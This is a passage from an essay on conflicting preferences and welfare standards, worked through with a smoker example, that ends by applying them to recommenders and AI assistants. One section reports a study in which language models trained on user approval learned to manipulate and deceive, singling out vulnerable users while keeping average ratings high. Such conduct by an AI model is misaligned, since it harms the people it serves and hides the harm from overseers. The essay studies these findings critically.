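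In practice we would probably wait for a hand in which she knew his cards and see whether she let him win. Most people would find that convincing, because they already assume that she isn't trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

### Adding what people say

We could also ask the smoker. According to *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, direct, reliable statements of preference can distinguish two worlds with the same record, as can interventions and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Asking would distinguish Clara from Dora, since only Clara would say before joining that she planned to exercise.

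It is difficult to establish which statements are reliable because, as Stuart Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences*, speech is also behaviour. An algorithm can treat "I want to quit" as a sound the smoker makes to earn approval, much as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech. Adding everything everyone has ever said to the data gives the algorithm more behaviour to explain, but the same silly explanations will fit it.

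Armstrong describes a hopeful possibility in which programmers label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the algorithm then understands enough to learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia. A few translated words can help to decipher a language in the same way. The labels would be the normative assumptions, and the algorithm might not need many of them.

He also describes how this could fail, because some biases closely resemble tastes. People will pay more for a bottle of wine if they have just been thinking about a high number, a bias psychologists call anchoring. They will also pay more for chocolate that tastes better, which nobody counts as a bias. In both cases the situation raises the price they will pay, so an algorithm with only a few labelled examples may draw the line between bias and taste in the wrong place. Evening cigarettes are at least as hard to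 classify. The smoker may have a taste for smoking in the evening, or the evening may trigger an unwanted craving. Armstrong thinks a more intelligent algorithm wouldn't necessarily do better, because its mistakes may come from unclear categories rather than a lack of intelligence.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both presumably reflect the same preferences, but some of the biases differ. For example, people seem to discount the future more steeply when they act than when they say what they want. Where the two disagree, an algorithm would have evidence that a bias affects one of them.

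This might reduce the number of assumptions an algorithm needs, as Martin hoped, and it can at least show where a person's approval and actions conflict. The smoker disapproves of smoking but smokes. A craving could be distorting what she does, or a wish to sound respectable could be distorting what she says. Her approval may also depend on when we ask. At New Year she approves of abstaining, but by nine in the evening she may sincerely say that one cigarette would be fine.

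## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count?

The smoker's behaviour and what she says about it don't settle what she wants, so anyone who wants to help her needs another standard. Economists and philosophers have proposed several, which we can compare using one version of her choice. Suppose a cigarette on a particular evening is worth 6 to her, abstaining brings a later benefit worth 10, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. At New Year, both rewards are in the future, so she values the cigarette at 3 and the benefit at 5, and resolves to abstain. When the evening comes, she values the cigarette at 6 and the benefit still at 5, so she smokes.

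### Whatever she chooses

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, defend the traditional standard in economics that people are better off with what they choose. They discuss a case much like the smoker's, in which someone commits to never smoking, is unexpectedly offered a pack later, and starts to smoke. They see nothing inconsistent in this. On their view, the smoker preferred at New Year to live without cigarettes in reach, and in the evening, when they were in reach anyway, she preferred to smoke.

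In their formula for menus, suppose that in her cool judgement abstaining is worth 4 and smoking 0, while the cigarette has a temptation of 6 and abstaining has none. A house without cigarettes is then worth 4 to her. In a house with cigarettes, she gets 6 − 6 = 0 if she smokes and 4 − 6 = −2 if she resists. A friend who removes the cigarettes therefore makes her better off, but a friend who persuades her not to smoke while they are still in the house makes her worse off.

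Gul and Pesendorfer favor this standard because it makes claims about welfare testable. If an economist calculates that a cigarette tax would benefit smokers but smokers vote against it, the economist's model is wrong. Under other standards, the economist can keep recommending the tax however smokers vote.

Their later essay, *The Case for Mindless Economics*, describes welfare analysis based on neuroscience as "a form of social activism". Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) objects that every measure of welfare, including one based on choices, rests on a value judgement. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the point about testing. A better answer is that a smoker's vote against a tax shows only what she wants on the day she votes.

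The standard also depends on finding a moment when she isn't tempted. *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* objects that temptation may itself remove a person's wish to commit. If the smoker is already craving a cigarette at New Year, she may keep a pack in the drawer, and Gul and Pesendorfer would have to conclude that the pack does her no harm. Another difficulty is that choosing can itself cause feelings such as guilt and pride. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) studied choices that affect other people and found that these feelings can make even choices between menus a poor measure of welfare. A smoker might likewise keep the pack because she enjoys refusing it.

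### What she wanted beforehand

Economists who study present bias usually set β to 1 when they judge how well someone has done. O'Donoghue and Rabin did this for their filmgoers by imagining a time before the first Saturday, when the person had nothing to decide yet and gave every Saturday equal weight. By this long-run standard, the naive man who missed the Johnny Depp film lost 13 when he could have lost only 3. The smoker gives up a benefit of 10 for a cigarette worth 6, so her lapse leaves her 4 worse off.

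One argument for the long-run standard is that the smoker holds the same view on every day but one. A month before, a week before and the day before, she would rather abstain that evening. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, reply that the result depends on whether we count all the dates from which she could consider the evening or only the occasions on which she actually has to decide. Most of those occasions may come in the evening, with cigarettes nearby. An unusual point of view can also be the best one, because people may understand their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate.

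Gul and Pesendorfer object that the long-run standard ignores when a policy starts. Suppose the smoker could vote on closing the tobacconist's for one evening. She would vote against closing it tonight, because she values smoking tonight at 6 and weighs the harm at 5. She would vote for closing it on an evening next month, because she values smoking then at only 3 and still weighs the harm at 5. Gul and Pesendorfer would respect both votes. The long-run standard favours closing the shop on either evening, for the sake of an earlier self whom they describe as "long dead".

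It is also less definite if she discounts hyperbolically, because a hyperbola has no β to set to 1. Suppose k is 0.2 per week and the benefit, four weeks after the cigarette, is worth only 7. Ten weeks ahead she prefers the cigarette, by 2.00 to 1.84. Twenty weeks ahead she slightly prefers to abstain, by 1.207 to 1.200. An economist who wants to side with her long-run self therefore has to decide how far in advance to measure her preference.

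### Only where her choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to pick a self:

x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available

They proved that a planner who followed the rule could not move someone from A to B to C and back to A while calling each step an improvement. They also proved that any rule that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice.

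An economist could still deny that the smoker's choices conflict by counting the same cigarette as a different option at each date. Bernheim and Rangel answer by imagining that somebody else chooses for her. A friend choosing between a red car and a green one for her can ask which she would pick, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But he can't give her "a cigarette that she chose in the evening", so if that were the option, he could learn nothing from her own choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choosing as a circumstance that may affect her choice but isn't part of what she gets, and accept that her two choices conflict.

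Their rule doesn't rank smoking against abstaining for her, because she has chosen each over the other. If New Year and the evening were her only chances to decide, a benefit above 12 would lead the rule to rank abstaining above smoking, because she would then abstain in the evening too.

The rule can rank surprisingly few options when a person has more chances to decide. Suppose a woman's β is 0.95, each period is a day, and her benefit of 10 arrives 28 days after the cigarette. In a simple choice she would abstain even in the evening, because the discounted benefit of 9.5 exceeds the cigarette's 6. But the rule also covers more complicated choices, such as one where, on each of the 27 days after tonight, someone offers her a smaller immediate reward for giving up the benefit.

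On the last of those days she would accept anything above 9.5. Foreseeing this, she would accept anything above about 9.03 the day before, and so on back to tomorrow, when she would accept anything above about 2.50. Waiting for that is worth only 2.38 to her tonight, so she smokes tonight. She could have had the full 10 by refusing every offer, but she knows she wouldn't. Because she smokes in this one arrangement, the rule doesn't rank abstaining above smoking.

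The effect grows with the delay. With the same β, a reward a year away would have to be about 135 million times as large as one today before the rule ranked it higher. Bernheim and Rangel accept that, with such a β, their rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement.

### Leaving out suspect choices

The rule ranks more options if an economist disregards some of the person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence that the person misunderstood what was on offer. In their example, someone chooses one thing after hearing the options described aloud and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we trust the first choice, because the person may not have been able to read the written part. They also mention that when American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road and get hit by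 a car coming from the right, nobody thinks they wanted to be hit.

"Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes" (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) models addiction as having a "hot" mode, in which cues lead a person to use a drug whatever her preferences. The paper therefore treats choices made in that mode as suspect evidence of what she prefers. Suppose a smoker resolves at New Year to quit, but one evening a cue triggers the hot mode and she smokes. If we leave out the evening choice, only the New Year choice counts, and we infer that she prefers to abstain.

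A pedestrian who steps in front of a car would say at once that he hadn't seen it, but a smoker sees the cigarettes, knows what they do, and buys them, so deciding whether the purchase was a mistake takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel want to settle such cases with evidence from psychology and neuroscience, but a brain recording alone can't show that acting on a craving is a mistake.

Another way to narrow the evidence is to ignore choices made in stages and keep only those that settle a person's whole future at once. On this approach, the best lifetime spending plan for someone with present bias is the one she prefers on the first day. If the first day is short compared with the rest of her life, this is nearly the same as the long-run standard.

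A person's preferences on the first day of a plan take priority partly because nobody can choose the past. At sixty, a woman can't choose how much she spent at thirty, so none of her choices can show that she would have wanted a different plan for those years. On the first day, the whole plan still lay ahead of her, so her choices could show what she wanted for all of it.

### A veto for every self

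We could instead call an option better only if all of a person's successive selves prefer it. This rule is attractive because no self loses, and it would allow Gruber and Köszegi's small cigarette tax with the revenue returned. But it doesn't settle whether the smoker should have her cigarette, because her New Year self prefers that she abstain and her evening self prefers that she smoke.

Gul and Pesendorfer object that requiring all of a person's selves to agree can also block things the person wants. The smoker votes to close the tobacconist's next month, but the self who would want a cigarette that evening would be worse off, so a planner who required unanimity would keep the shop open against her vote.

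Economists who use this standard usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel found that, under this assumption, if a man spends nothing until the last day of his life and then spends everything, no other plan counts as an improvement. Any other plan would leave less for his last self, who doesn't care how he lived before. The result holds even if the man has no present bias and would hate the plan. We could assume instead that later selves do care about the past, but we can't infer from their choices how much.

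### The desires she endorses

All the standards so far treat the smoker's craving as one more preference to count or leave out. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that what matters is how people regard their own desires. He described two addicts with the same craving, one who hates it and struggles against it without success, and another who is glad of it and would try to bring it back if it weakened. The first wants not to be moved by his craving, which is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about his desires.

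Frankfurt wanted to explain freedom of the will, but his distinction also suggests a standard for welfare, on which we count the desires that a person, on reflection, wants to act on. The smoker wants to smoke but wishes she didn't, so her desire to quit counts. By this standard, a smoker with the same record who was content with her habit would be better off keeping it. That fits how most people would treat the two women, and the standard doesn't favour a desire merely because it came earlier.

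Another philosopher, Gary Watson, asked why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. The smoker can disown her craving, but she could also disown her disapproval of it if she decided that she had picked it up from her sister. We would then need a third desire to settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel run into the same regress when they consider letting people choose which of their own choices should count. The smoker would have to decide this before the evening, while the cigarette was still some way off, so her decision would share whatever bias her New Year choice had. If we then asked her to choose between that decision and the evening choice, we would have no natural place to stop.

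Reflection can also go wrong. The girl who is starving herself to be thin may sincerely disown her hunger, and the smoker may sincerely endorse smoking a cigarette while she is craving it. A defender of this standard can require that people reflect calmly, with accurate information and without pressure from others. These conditions would exclude the smoker's judgment but perhaps not the girl's, since she may be calm and well informed. If we add conditions until she gives the answer we think is right, we are no longer relying on her reflection.

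### Is there a rational person underneath?

Many behavioural economists ask what a person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a view they find doubtful as psychology and as philosophy.

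Suppose we correct all of a smoker's false beliefs, so that she knows exactly what tonight's cigarette will do to her. She still has to decide how much tonight matters compared with next month, and no rule of logic or arithmetic settles that. Removing her craving as well would change what she wants without correcting her reasoning, because a craving is a feeling and not a step in an argument. A smoker who reasoned perfectly might still prefer to abstain when she considers it at New Year, and prefer to smoke when evening comes.

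The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the critique. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that we can purify preferences in the structural sense without supposing that a rational agent is hidden inside a person.

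That answers the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it doesn't help much with the smoker. She could make her attitudes consistent by giving up either cigarettes or her resolution, and consistency alone is no reason to choose one over the other. Purification works better for the pedestrian, who wants only one thing and is wrong about how to get it.

### More to choose from

In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira quotes two reasons that the economist Ian Little gave in 1949 for letting people have what they would choose: they are likely to be happier, and it is simply a good thing for them to be able to have it. Lapses of willpower cast doubt on the first reason but not the second.

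Sugden's alternative to purification is close to Little's second reason. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he argued that it is good for people to have more options, whatever they turn out to want and even if what they want keeps changing. His argument requires only that a person take responsibility for her actions over time, not that her preferences be consistent. The smoker must regard both the $300 she spent at New Year and the cigarette she smoked on the twelfth evening as her own doing. By this standard, the shop should keep selling cigarettes, the clinic should keep selling its programme, and nobody needs to work out which purchase was the mistake.

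The obvious difficulty for Sugden's view is that some people pay to have fewer options. The diner who dislikes resisting burgers is better off at a restaurant that doesn't serve them. Commitment contracts are an even harder case, because the chance to sign one at New Year is an extra option, but signing it removes an option in February. A defender of Sugden could point out that few people buy such contracts, but some of those who refuse, like Laibson's woman with a chore, still have conflicting preferences.

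Sugden intended his standard for people working out the terms on which to live and trade with one another, and it suits that purpose well. A shopkeeper can't examine every customer's second-order desires, but a friend who knows the smoker well, and whom she has asked for help, is better placed to consider hers.

### The case for the evening self

Several of these standards favor the New Year self over the evening self, at least under some conditions. Bernheim and Rangel also describe the opposite view, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and think about it too intellectually from a distance. Another reason to take the evening self seriously, according to Ainslie, is that people who treat every pleasure as a dangerous precedent can become unable to enjoy any.

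Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people regret restraint more as time passes. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) describes one of their studies, in which college students said they had relaxed too much during a recent winter break but had spent too much of the previous year's break studying and working. Kivetz and Keinan argue that this happens because guilt about having fun fades, while the sense of having missed out lasts and often grows.

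Keinan and Kivetz's working paper *Repenting Hyperopia* also discusses people who commit themselves to pleasure. In earlier research by Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, people chose luxuries when the reward was some way off but changed their minds when it was imminent. Their long-run selves wanted the luxury and their short-run selves wanted to be sensible, so economists who side with the long-run self are not always siding with restraint.

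This doesn't help the smoker's evening self much, because Keinan and Kivetz accept that longtime smokers who become seriously ill are likely to regret having smoked. But it might apply to how she quits. If she turns down every party for a year because people will be smoking there, she may one day regret missing the parties more than she would have regretted a few cigarettes.

In *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020) argue that choosing pleasure over something useful is a failure of self-control only if the choice violates the person's long-term goals and the person expects to regret it. By the same standard, a student who promised himself a proper rest over winter break but studied through it may have failed at self-control. The regrets that Kivetz and Keinan found would then support counting such a student's long-term goals, which included some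 fun, rather than what he wanted at the time.

Distant regret may be distorted too. Someone looking back after a year may remember the missed party and forget how worried they were about the exam. Asking people about long-term regret can also influence what they do. In Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia*, which includes experiments at a shopping mall and during Thanksgiving, people who thought about their long-term regrets bought more pleasurable things and spent more. A shop could ask its customers the same question to increase sales.

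The table applies each standard to the smoker's evening, and to a friend who wonders at New Year whether to hide her cigarettes.

| Standard | What is better for her that evening? | Should the friend hide the cigarettes? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | Smoking, once she has a pack | Yes, if she would choose that at New Year |
| Long-run preferences, with β set to 1 | Abstaining | Yes |
| Only choices that never conflict | Unranked | No answer |
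| The same, leaving out choices made near a cue | Abstaining | Yes |
| Agreement among all her selves | Unranked | No answer |
| Desires she endorses on reflection | Abstaining, if she disowns the craving | Yes, on the same condition |
| Purified preferences | Abstaining, if she smoked because of an error | Yes, on the same condition |
| Opportunity | Whichever she chooses | No |
| Short-run preferences | Smoking | No |

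## What happens when a recommender or assistant learns from lapses?

A friend thinking of hiding the smoker's cigarettes can first decide which of the smoker's preferences should count. The makers of a recommender, a program that chooses which posts or videos to show someone, often make this decision without discussing it, by training the program on what people click and watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a program to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

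### A feed that is hard to leave

In their model, a reader has an impulsive system and a deliberate one. If a post hooks the impulsive system, she goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate system decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, and correctly predicts how long she will get stuck there.

Suppose each post is worth 1.5 to her, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. After each post there is a 90% chance that she still wants more, so on average she wants ten posts and gains 5. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her, but she keeps reading for as long as they hook her. Let q be the chance that she still wants more, p the chance that a post hooks her, v the value of a post and W the value of her time. Then, on average,

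posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts she reads | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

As the posts become more "moreish", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, she reads more and gets less out of it. At 15 posts she gains nothing, and if they become any more moreish she quits. An engineer who tracked only reading time would see steady progress until she quit.

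But reading for longer can also benefit her. If the posts never hooked her but held her interest for longer, so that she wanted to read 14 of them, she would gain 7, and the engineer would see 14 posts read in either case.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the content people use most is worse for them than other content on offer, it must be more moreish, or take longer to satisfy them while giving them less each time, or both. As an example of the second case, a series of rambling tutorials might be worth 1.1 each and satisfy her after 20, for a gain of 2, when better ones worth 1.5 each would have satisfied her after ten. Moreish content isn't always worse. If the posts that hook her half the time were worth 1.7 each, she would read 11 and gain 6, more than she gets from the posts in the first row.

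The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so greed doesn't cause the problem. The model assumes that the deliberate system's preferences are the user's real preferences, as the two-system version of IRL did.

### Limits on phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much phone use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a randomly chosen group set daily limits for the apps on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they reached it.

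Over 12 weeks, the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Nobody paid people to set limits, but 78% set some that were strict enough to stop them and were still using those limits in the final weeks. Most commitment contracts attract far fewer people, perhaps because they put money at risk and are harder to get out of.

Separately, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less. Use therefore seems habit-forming, as smoking is in Becker and Murphy's model. Allowing for this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

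The 22-minute figure is more reliable than the 31% figure, which depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The participants volunteered during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal. Some may have set limits to please the researchers, but that is less likely to explain why they kept the limits for 12 weeks. Even if the 31% figure is right, a recommender that treated all scrolling as a lapse would be wrong about most of it.

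### What readers said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with to what they say they want. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

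People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But its political tweets were much angrier than those in the other set, and people rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

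Some kinds of engagement may be better guides to people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values. The accounts they followed tended to express those values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted leaned slightly against them (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, while their replies hardly did. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they dislike may get more of them, though the study didn't test this directly. Such a reply needn't be a lapse, since someone can think a post deserves an answer and still wish she had never seen it.

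### Watching who comes back

A platform could also ignore what people do during a visit and look at whether they return. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues assume that each visit makes later visits more likely in two ways. The impulsive effect fades quickly and the effect of real value fades slowly:

rate of return = base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t))

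Here t is the time since a past visit, a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of further visits it prompts through impulse and through value, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.4, b₁ is 1 per day and b₂ is 0.1 per day. Then 86% of the impulsive returns come within two days, compared with 18% of the returns driven by value. With enough visits, an algorithm can use this difference in timing to separate the two kinds of return.

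On simulated users, the method found content of the highest possible value, while maximising engagement gave them about half as much value even when their two systems conflicted only a little. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addiction, such as that of the smoker who went back to the tobacconist for years. The method can also undervalue a service that works, such as a housing website, because a person who finds a flat there has no reason to return the following week.

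### Asking people and interrupting them

A recommender could instead ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. There were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

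Answers can also be aspirational. A man may ask for documentaries because he would like to be someone who watches them, and then never watch any. Or he may say what he thinks the questioner wants to hear. Platforms also collect far fewer answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to check what the clicks mean. If people say they wanted ten posts but read 14, as in the third row of the table, the four extra posts imply that p is 4/5. Reducing unwanted reading to zero would be a poor goal, though, because a platform could achieve it by driving everyone away.

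Some platforms let people schedule their own reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld's *Learning to Take a Break* instead proposes an algorithm that learns when to interrupt each user. The timing matters because breaks also take up time. Suppose a break takes as long as a post, is worth nothing in itself, and never satisfies the reader's wish for more. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas, replacing one post in ten with a break raises the value of the 14-post feed from 1 to about 1.3, but replacing one in five lowers it to about 0.7. If the posts never hooked her, any break would only waste her time.

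### Thumbs up for a chatbot

Chatbots can also learn from momentary approval, such as a thumbs-up after an answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so average ratings would hide the problem.

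Real users sometimes approve of answers they may later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users approved more often than usual of those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most users who gave a thumbs-up may have had no regrets, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may simply want to defer to Claude.

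A chatbot that acts like a friend can also keep people coming back after they have begun to enjoy it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions cold and formal and others warm and eager to form a relationship. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

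About 23% of participants grew more attached to their chatbot while liking it less, much as a rat can want sugar more without enjoying it more. An algorithm that inferred value from return visits would probably misjudge how much these people valued the chatbot. It would be more accurate for the 45% whose liking and attachment rose together. The study doesn't show that anyone used the chatbot compulsively, because the researchers asked for daily conversations. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

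### Should an assistant hold someone to a plan?

Suppose that at New Year the smoker tells her shopping assistant not to order cigarettes, even if she asks for them, and on the twelfth evening she does ask.

The phone limits are a simple version of this arrangement, and most people kept them, which suggests that some users would welcome a refusal. The assistant would be enforcing a rule the user made herself, unlike a friend who hides her cigarettes without being asked. Obeying her latest request isn't neutral either, since it always favors the evening self.

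The law of trusts and professions also offers some support. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain how to build AI for companies with fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that a doctor or trustee owes the people who rely on them. An assistant built this way would have to put the smoker's interests ahead of the tobacconist's. But its designers would first have to work out what her best interests are, and the duty of loyalty doesn't settle whether they should side with her New Year self or her evening self.

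One argument against refusing is that she may have learned something since New Year, like Schelling's man who finds out that he is dying of something else. Another is that she may get used to being managed. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wanted it to discipline them. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, but they warn that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can disempower her. That objection is strong against an assistant that guesses from her messages that she would like to quit and starts refusing, but weaker if she asked for the rule. And if Bénabou and Tirole are right, a month of refusals would teach her nothing about her own willpower.

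A delay, like the 24 hours' notice Schelling suggested, deals with some of these worries because it blocks a passing temptation but lets her act on a real change of mind. Suppose the assistant lets her cancel the rule, but only from the next day, as with the phone limits. With β at 1/2, as in the vote on the tobacconist's, she wants to smoke tonight but would rather abstain tomorrow, so she leaves the rule in place. If she learned something that cut the benefit of abstaining from 10 to 4, its discounted value would be 2, less than the 3 for tomorrow's cigarette, and she would cancel the rule.

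The right delay depends on her discount curve. On the hyperbolic curve used earlier, her rankings crossed a week before the cigarette, so with one day's notice she would still cancel the rule. She would need a notice period of more than a week. If she later had a good reason to change her mind, she would have to wait just as long for the assistant to comply, and she would probably walk to the shop instead.
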